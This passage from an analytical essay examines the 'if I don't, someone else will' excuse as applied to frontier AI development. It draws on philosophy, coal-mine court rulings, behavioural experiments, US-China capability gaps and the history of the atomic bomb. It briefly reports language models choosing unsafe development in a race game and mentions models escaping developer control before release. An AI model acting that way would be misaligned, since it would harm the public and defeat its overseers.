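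A more dangerous replacement or rival raises a different problem. In the earlier example, a careful company that joined a race against a more reckless one cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 35%, as long as competition made neither of them hurry. The chance would be zero if both stayed out, so together they impose a 35% risk on everybody, which is a good reason to condemn what they do as a group. But if the reckless company is going ahead regardless, everyone is safer when the careful one joins. When Parfit discusses groups that could help people by acting together, he similarly makes each member's duty depend on believing that enough of the others will do their part. An assurance game has the same structure. A developer has a duty to hold back if it expects its rivals to do so, but may not have that duty if it is sure they won't.

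Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, distinguishes more sharply between being responsible for a harm and making a difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned about as badly without any one of them. Kutz thinks each airman was still accountable for the destruction, because he intentionally took part in what they did together. He holds that anyone who knowingly joins a common project is accountable for the harm it does, whatever difference he makes.

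On this view George is accountable for the laboratory's weapons if he works there, whether or not the other man would have done as much harm or more. This doesn't show that he should refuse the job, because someone can have a good reason to take part in a harmful project and still owe an explanation, and perhaps compensation, to the people it harms. Kutz's account works best for people inside one organisation, who share its aims. An engineer at Anthropic takes part in what Anthropic builds, but it is harder to say that Anthropic and its Chinese competitors have a common project, since each would prefer the other to stop. Each could still be accountable under Parfit's principle, which doesn't require them to share an intention.

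Anyone who takes part only because others would do it anyway should also want the others stopped. If George really took the job to keep a worse man out of it, he would be pleased if the government closed the laboratory, even though he would lose his job. A company that gives the same reason for building AI should support an enforceable rule that binds its rivals and itself. If it opposes every such rule, its rivals' conduct is probably not its main reason.

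### The same excuse in court

Mining companies and government agencies make the same argument about coal, saying that if one mine doesn't supply it, another will. Courts have had to decide whether the companies and agencies may assume this. The courts mainly ask whether the claim is true, which the philosophers grant for the sake of argument.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases covered about two billion tons of coal and would extend the life of two of the country's largest mines. The law required the bureau to compare the environmental effects of granting the leases with those of refusing them. The bureau had concluded that national carbon dioxide emissions would be much the same either way, because power stations would otherwise buy coal elsewhere.

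The court rejected this assumption of perfect substitution because the bureau had given no evidence for it and it contradicted ordinary economics. If a large supply of cheap coal disappears, the price goes up. Other mines produce more, but some power stations burn less coal or switch to another fuel. So other mines wouldn't necessarily supply the same quantity at the same price. The court ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but didn't cancel the leases. It ruled on the bureau's reasoning and left open whether the coal should be mined. A court might be less demanding today, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer much more to agencies in reviews of this kind.

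The economics gives a rough formula for the replacement fraction. Suppose that for each 1% rise in price, other mines raise their output by a% and buyers cut their purchases by b%. If the missing mine is a small part of the market, then

replacement fraction = a / (a + b)

If a is 3 and b is 1, other mines replace three-quarters of the lost coal, and the remaining quarter stays in the ground. Other mines replace all the lost coal only if buyers don't respond to the price at all, or if those mines can produce any amount without the price rising.

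The New South Wales Land and Environment Court heard a similar argument in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine, near the town of Gloucester, to produce coking coal for making steel. Over its life, the mine would emit greenhouse gases equivalent to about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Customers burning the coal would emit at least 36 million tonnes more. About 95% of the emissions would therefore come from burning coal that somebody else might have supplied.

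Brian Fisher, an economist who gave evidence for the company, argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investment would go to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that Australian mines have some of the world's highest environmental standards, and that their better coal produces relatively low emissions in steelmaking. Safety-minded AI companies also rely on the argument that whoever replaced them would be worse.

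Suppose he was right that the replacement coal would be dirtier, say by 10%. Refusing the mine would increase emissions only if other mines replaced more than about 91% of its coal. If they replaced three-quarters of it, they would emit 0.75 × 1.1, or about 83%, of what the mine would have emitted, so refusal would still prevent about 17% of the emissions. A company that defends its work by saying it is cleaner or safer than its rivals also needs evidence that those rivals would replace nearly all of its output.

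The court heard conflicting evidence about demand. Manley, a geologist who testified for the company, forecast that the world's seaborne trade in this kind of coal would grow from 300 million tonnes a year to 370 million by 2035. Tim Buckley, an energy analyst called by local opponents of the mine, cited a scenario in which demand for coking coal falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040 as countries act to limit warming. He thought existing and approved mines could meet the world's future demand. His testimony is good evidence against the claim that somebody would dig a new mine in Rocky Hill's place. It is weaker evidence that stopping Rocky Hill would reduce emissions, since steelmakers who can easily buy coal from an existing mine may burn just as much.

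Brian Preston, the court's Chief Judge, refused permission in February 2019. In the passage reproduced in Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, he found "no certainty" that a new mine abroad would make up the lost volume. That would depend on prices, demand and other sources of supply, and the court couldn't assume it without evidence about these. He also thought developed countries might encourage developing countries to limit their emissions by limiting their own first. This is close to one of Glover's side effects, in which the refusal may change what the supposed replacement does. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) says his review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the substitution defence.

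Preston cited the American decision but went further, arguing that an unacceptable environmental impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical other project might cause the same impact. This is a moral claim as well as an economic one, and it resembles Williams's view that people are responsible for what they themselves do. Preston could make it because, as Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains, he was deciding whether the mine should go ahead. The American judges were only reviewing how an agency had reached its decision. But Preston was writing about a hypothetical replacement, so he didn't have to address the hardest case, in which the replacement is certain and worse.

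The mine also faced obstacles besides the ruling on substitution. *After the (coal) dust settles* (Thomas, Bateman and Reid, 2019) says Preston thought the mine's social and visual impacts were the better reason for refusing it.

Both decisions put the burden of proof on whoever uses the excuse. The same rule would suit AI, though the evidence would be different. If a leading company stopped, its rivals would gain some of its customers, researchers and computer chips, which would speed them up, but they would also lose a competitor to keep up with and a source of models to copy, which would slow them down. Nobody is entitled to assume these effects cancel out exactly.

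### How people behave when someone else might act

Experiments can show how often the excuse changes behaviour, but not whether it is a good one. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech gave people a choice between receiving money and saving the life of a real mouse. In the basic version, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the group version, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice, and all the mice died if anyone chose the money. Each person knew that refusing the money would save the mice only if the other seven also refused.

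A significantly larger share of people chose the money when deciding in a group than when deciding alone. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment that replaced the mice with donations to charity, and the effect grew when people repeated the experiment. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome explained much of the difference.

Like Parfit's two gunmen, each of these participants could think that the harm was already certain. But that excuse depends on how they expect the others to behave. Suppose that each of the other seven refuses the money with probability q, independently of the rest. The expected number of mice that one person kills by taking the money is then 8 × q⁷. If q is 0.5, this is about 0.06, far less than the one mouse he would kill when deciding alone. If q is 0.9, it is 3.8. When q is above about 0.74, taking the money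 does more expected harm in the group than alone, so being in the group gives each person a stronger reason to refuse, because the mice survive only if everyone does.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested a situation closer to George's in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They examined whether people were more likely to take a selfish action when another participant could take it if they declined than when nobody else could. They call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse. The possibility of being replaced made people more inclined to take the action when there was no social norm against it, but not when a social norm classed it as immoral.

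This result gives some support to Glover's point about moral climate. A scientist who publicly refuses weapons work may not stop the research, but he may help maintain a norm that makes the excuse less persuasive to the next applicant. The result also suggests that the excuse should be powerful in AI now, because there is no settled norm against building a more capable model, and many people regard doing so as admirable. However, a norm that withstands small sums in a laboratory might not withstand billions of dollars and a fear of China.

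### A race played for money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment whose setting is closer to AI development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which both men co-authored, describes the experiment's rules and compares the human players with language models.

Two players act as companies in a race. In every round, each secretly chooses to develop safely, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moves it forward 1.5. An unsafe player earns 2.4 points in a round against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. A safe player earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they tie. The winner may then suffer a setback that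 wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

For players who make the same choice in every round, these rules give the following average earnings:

| This player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
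| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the lowest risk, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At the two higher risks, this simplified game is an assurance game, in which a player does best by matching the rival's choice. Players who can change their minds are more tempted to play unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round wins the whole prize. Even at the 90% maximum, playing just one unsafe round carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player earns about 99 points on average.

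An evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts unsafe play in about 99% of choices at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The study's 341 participants didn't behave this way. Its main planned comparison found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions. Over the first five rounds, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. Their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, predicted almost nothing about how they would play.

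So people seem to have responded more to their rival than to the size of the danger. This is some evidence for both the worry that one developer's carelessness makes others careless and the hope that caution spreads the same way. However, the analysis linking players' choices to their opponent's last move was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the planned comparison.

Pham and colleagues then had seven language models play the same game, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafely 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, because it played unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average, but its choices followed a different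 pattern. For most models, runs varied much less from one another than people did.

These rates are weak evidence of how an AI system would behave in a real race. Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points when the personality described for a model's imaginary executive changed from the most cautious to the least cautious. In a test of whether it understood the game, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

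The game also doesn't test how people or models respond to a shared catastrophe. Only the winner can suffer the setback, and the loser keeps his earnings however recklessly either player behaved. Nobody outside the race is harmed. A player who acts unsafely because his rival did is protecting his chance of a prize, and he has no victims, so he needs no excuse. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's points, or money promised to a charity, the game would show whether people take more care when their haste could harm others, and whether they still do so when they expect their rival to be reckless anyway.

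## Whether a rival would build it anyway: the United States and China

The judge in the Rocky Hill case refused to assume, without evidence, that another mine would replace the lost coal. The American argument for racing relies on a similar claim, that China would build the same AI systems if the United States held back. Few people doubt that Chinese companies would keep building AI, but how long they would take without American models to follow is less clear. The evidence suggests a delay at least as long as their current lag, and possibly twice as long.

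### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. By this measure, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had seen. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). It matched American models that were only two months old by DeepSeek's own figures. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored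 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers in both countries train with public tests in mind, and many buy training data for the tests they are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

The lag also depends on the skill. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, with earlier American ones. The Chinese model matched an American one from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since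 January 2026. The AISI and Epoch AI figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they are only an indirect guide to the gap between the countries.

Some results make China look closer still. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, topped a widely watched coding leaderboard in July, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put China's lag at just 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He based this on one test, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A small difference in scores can represent months of progress. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind overall, although the model answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science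 questions correctly, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5.

By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested it might reach nine months, and gave scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on an index whose methods had recently changed. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that progress comes in jumps as models are released, so an estimate of the gap made just after a big Chinese release will tend to be too low. Most of the evidence fits a lag of six or seven months, though four to nine is possible depending on the skill and the month.

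### What China gains by following

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It argues that Chinese companies benefit from "drafting", like a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation. They can also copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, or read about a promising technique without paying for the experiments that failed. If they wait a few months, they can buy the same specialised data, and the simulated tasks on which models practise by trial and error, much more cheaply. Spies can steal research secrets or whole models. Chinese companies also get American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, which ChinaTalk treats as a separate problem.

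To estimate how much all this is worth, ChinaTalk starts with work by IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
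3. They are actually six or seven months ahead.
4. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of catching up to distillation, using the limited evidence available, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 or 14 months behind the United States if it couldn't follow so closely. Its author suspects that following closely saves China slightly more than IFP's estimate of 6.5 months, because IFP counts only distillation. The author would also add about two months to America's current lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months before that.

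The weakest step is attributing the smaller gap to distillation. If Chinese companies were simply better at getting results from few chips, they would also be 6.5 months behind instead of 13, and an American slowdown wouldn't take that advantage away. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests testing such explanations by whether a trick helps companies with few chips more than companies with many. Published Chinese innovations mostly fail this test. DeepSeek has found important ways to make models cheaper to run, but American companies can adopt them too, and have 16 times the computing power to use them with. Distillation does help followers more, because they can learn from more advanced American models, while the leader has no more advanced model to learn from.

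Distillation can work. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The newspaper also cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that China's lag could almost double without distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report mainly about the spread of Chinese models in America, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

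Beren (2026) strongly disagrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He thinks that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a new model a very good start at reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic described "very mixed". Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation at all. ChinaTalk thinks that China has gained most from following America in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and that it is closest to America there. CAISI's private programming test gives that claim little support, because GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 61% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

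If Beren is right, China might reach each new level of capability about seven months after America would have, even with nothing to copy. The delay would be about 13 months if ChinaTalk is right.

### An accidental test

Since September, American measures have cut Chinese companies off from some of this help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November limits the amount of advanced computing power that data centres abroad can rent to Chinese companies.

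Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but didn't. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on the defences against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release to early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

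Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that less distillation quickly slows the refinements that go into intermediate releases, while less computing power holds back the long initial training of a new flagship. Events so far fit this account, but the evidence is thin because it comes mostly from anonymous sources, companies often miss release dates, and the two measures came close together. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models several times its size.

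American companies also kept advancing throughout, so this tests how much China depends on them, not what it would do if they stopped. If Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind in late 2027, with distillation and overseas chips both largely cut off, ChinaTalk's estimate will look too high. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, can sustain long training runs.

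### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers limits on what American companies can use to build AI, such as computing power or automated research, and longer delays before they release finished models. It expects the limits to shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. American companies could therefore give up a big share of their computing power and lose less of their lead than one might expect, especially while China is short of chips.

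IFP's figures give a rough idea of how much of its lead America would lose by using less computing power. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if it produces a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American companies halved the computing power they used for development, and drafting was still worth 6.5 months to China, the American lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. If they cut it to a quarter, the lead would disappear. But if drafting always recovers half of the lead that computing power gives, because a follower has less to copy when the leader is less far ahead, America would still be 3.25 months ahead even with a quarter of the computing power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold computing advantage with one to two years. On that estimate, each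 halving would shorten the lead from computing power by more, between 3.6 and 7.2 months, though America would also start with a longer lead.

These calculations use data from years when people did most of the research. If the United States stopped using AI systems to improve their successors and China didn't, a Chinese model six months behind might be good enough to start improving itself, and the old relationship between chips and progress might no longer hold. This seems to be the most serious objection to one country limiting automated research on its own. China would still have far fewer chips to run its artificial researchers, but no one knows how much that would slow them.

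If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap between the two countries' best models to stay about the same, or even widen. But the visible gap would shrink, because in the first months of the delay China would be catching up with American models already released while better ones were held back. A seven-month lead could look like one month on a public leaderboard. Congress would then hear that China had nearly won, and would probably want the delay to end.

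ChinaTalk doesn't count delaying a model's release as pacing, because capabilities would grow just as fast. A delay gives testers time to find out whether a model would help a customer build a weapon. It protects much less against a model that escapes its developer's control before release, or a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

### A replacement that arrives late

A delay affects the replacement fraction only if people become better prepared during it. Suppose American companies stopped advancing today and so didn't build a system they would have finished a year from now. China would build that system about 18 months from now if it kept to its current lag, or about 25 months from now if ChinaTalk is right about drafting. The fractions below use invented reductions in danger, and assume that China is certain to build the system and that its version is no more dangerous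 than an American one.

| If a year of safety work removes | China is 6.5 months later | China is 13 months later |
|---|---|---|
| none of the danger | 1 | 1 |
| a quarter of the danger | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| half of the danger | 0.69 | 0.47 |

If China's version is more dangerous, the fraction rises in proportion. If a year of work halves the danger, a 13-month delay helps unless the Chinese version would be more than twice as dangerous as the American one. A 6.5-month delay no longer helps if the Chinese version is 1.5 times as dangerous. The disagreement between Beren and ChinaTalk about distillation therefore also affects how reckless China would have to be for an American pause to backfire.

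The table also assumes that China would use the safety work. If Americans spent the time learning to control AI but kept the results secret, or if Chinese developers ignored them, the Chinese system would be no less dangerous. For its restraint to help, the American government would have to publish safety methods while keeping secret the methods that make models more capable, although the same research sometimes improves both safety and capability.

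Several things could shorten the delay. If American companies bought fewer chips, manufacturers would want to sell them elsewhere, which would put pressure on export controls. A stolen copy of the best American model would immediately remove China's current lag, though Chinese researchers would still have to take the next steps themselves. Companies that can no longer copy other companies' models may also start to develop their own ideas. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could help ByteDance catch up with the leader but would rarely put it ahead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. An American pause might slow China for a year or two and make it a stronger competitor afterwards.

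For a single American company, the fraction is much closer to 1. If another American company is two months behind, and a year of safety work again removes half the danger, the fraction is 0.89. Anthropic or OpenAI can still truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, but mainly because the other would carry on.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

These estimates assume that China wants what America is building. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this and criticises the idea that the two countries are racing to superintelligence.

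The post on Astral Codex Ten describes Beijing's strategy as "fast follow". According to the post, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accepts having models a year or two behind in the meantime. It hopes to win by using them in factories, robots and drones. The post argues that a government that believed in superintelligence wouldn't be so relaxed about being a year behind. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says the word "race" oversimplifies two different sets of goals, with America ahead in software and China in physical uses of AI. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Beijing is encouraging distillation to make AI cheap enough to spread through manufacturing.

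Spending fits this account. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. But he said that export controls and a shortage of capital constrain Chinese companies, so their budgets partly reflect what they can buy. The smuggling and the rented data centres suggest they would use many more chips if they could get them.

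China's government has also put political control ahead of rapid technological development in the past. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides China's AI policy into four periods, including a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, when the Communist Party reasserted its authority over technology companies. The Party then loosened restrictions to help the economy. This suggests that China's leaders can slow their companies down but are less willing to do so when economic growth is weak.

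Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng considers AGI a goal worth risking his company for. In July, Xi Jinping gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls his biggest speech on AI yet, and the Trivium China Podcast reported that he recommitted the country to open-source AI. The House committee sees open models as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Such a strategy would require very good models but not superintelligence.

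A country that follows quickly would probably build superintelligence soon after America did, whether or not its leaders believe in it today, but it is much less likely to build it first. AI Under Heaven reports one person's guess, heard in China, that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The guess is about only one company, but it illustrates how an American success can turn a Chinese sceptic into a competitor. Every Chinese laboratory now knows that large language models work, but no one has yet shown them that superintelligence does. If America shows them, China may start racing for superintelligence because of that success, even if it wasn't racing before.

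### Who told the story of the race

American companies have had good commercial reasons to say that China is close behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story back to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that strict rules on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, told Congress that China was spending three times more than America on AI. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and he later ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Leopold Aschenbrenner, after publishing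 his essays on the race, started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

The article concedes that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. Its publisher, Transformer, has interests too, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The article discloses this funding and names the foundation among those that helped shape the Biden administration's policy on China.

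The claim that China would build the technology anyway can be true even if the people making it profit from it, so it makes sense to check each part against sources who don't. CAISI and the UK institute confirm that China is only months behind. No comparable evidence shows that China would reach superintelligence on its own, or that it would refuse to slow down if America did, and an argument against restraint depends on those claims.

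The same story has been used to support very different policies, which is also suspicious. The Biden administration used it to justify export controls, the Trump administration to justify deregulation, and defence contractors to ask for larger military budgets. Anthropic uses it to argue for policies that would hurt its Chinese competitors. Anthropic does seem willing to lose money for its beliefs, since its defences against distillation may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. But those defences also stop rivals from selling cheap imitations of its product.

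### Whether the United States would stop if China did

Americans who ask whether China would pause seldom ask whether the United States would. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. None had a clear answer. Qian concludes that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better", and that people anxious about losing will always find a reason to get further ahead first.

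She examines several of these reasons. People point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for missing chips. They mention prominent researchers who have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They say China has more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same internet. If people keep making these arguments while China is behind on every measure, a slower China might not reassure them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who put America's lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone could reason the same way about a lead of 18 months.

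Some evidence suggests that Washington will hold back when a model alarms officials. In June 2026 the Trump administration took about a day to decide to cut off access to the most powerful American model, according to guests on ChinaTalk. One of them, Chris McGuire, thought the release of Mythos had fundamentally changed the administration's AI policy. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's newest models when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out. So officials accepted a delay with a Chinese competitor close behind. But the restrictions applied to who could use a model, and the companies kept developing better ones. Those companies are also racing one another, and would keep racing without Chinese competition.

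China has less reason than the United States to hold back alone, because it has better evidence that its rival would build the technology anyway. If Chinese companies stopped, American companies would still reach each new level of capability at about the same time, because they already get there first. The replacement fraction for China is therefore close to 1 for a catastrophe that begins at the frontier, although Chinese restraint would reduce some separate dangers, such as criminals using open Chinese models without safeguards. The fraction for the United States is probably lower, because an American pause would take away the models that China learns from.

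## What happened when states and companies held back

Neither the United States nor China has stopped developing AI, so nobody has seen how one would respond if the other did. Some evidence comes from states that considered giving up a weapon, and in one case did, and from AI companies that refused military work and paused their own training. With both the atomic bomb and biological weapons, one side ended up racing against a programme that had already stopped.

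### The atomic bomb

The Allied scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reason, as an article in The New York Review of Books explains. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and the Allies knew that Germany was interested in heavy water, which some reactors need.

Germany had given up on a bomb in 1942 and its physicists were working towards a reactor, so the Allies had no German bomb to race against, whatever the physicists' motives. After the war the British interned ten German scientists and secretly recorded their conversations. Bernstein and Cassidy write in Physics Today that the internees believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard the news from Hiroshima. The internees then claimed to have kept the bomb from Hitler on purpose, which Bernstein and Cassidy call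 self-serving. *War on Heisenberg*, in the London Review of Books, is kinder to them and takes the recordings as further evidence that they were reluctant to build a bomb, though it adds that Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, apparently thought one impracticable.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. He had doubted for some time that his work there was justified, but he worried that the Germans might find a shortcut to the bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he says he resigned as soon as he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before. He left before Christmas 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

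Almost everyone else stayed. According to CERN Courier, few people at the laboratory questioned whether they should continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Many had instead begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

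The purpose of the project may also have changed before the scientists noticed. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned this recollection, and another suggestion is that Groves was testing Rotblat's loyalty.

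For the bombs of 1945, the replacement fraction was about 0, because no other country could have built one that year. (Whether the war would have killed more people without them is a separate question.) The Allies were racing a German project that didn't exist, and their work sped up the Soviet one. The Soviet Union would surely have built a bomb eventually, but spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy.

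### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test came earlier than most American officials had expected. Some of them wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. The committee's report of 30 October 1949 estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present advised against trying.

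They explained why in two annexes. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the United States should never produce the weapon. They feared it might become a weapon of genocide and hoped American restraint would set an example. They also argued that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the earlier accounting, they thought L, the loss from coming second, was small.

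Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the other annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought instruments would probably detect another country's progress towards a test, even without inspections. The six wanted the United States to hold back whatever the Soviet Union did, while Fermi and Rabi were closer to treating the situation as an assurance game.

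President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes. An aide to Secretary of State Dean Acheson later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said yes, he replied that he had no choice. He apparently didn't ask whether the Russians would still do it if the United States held back, or how much it would matter if they did.

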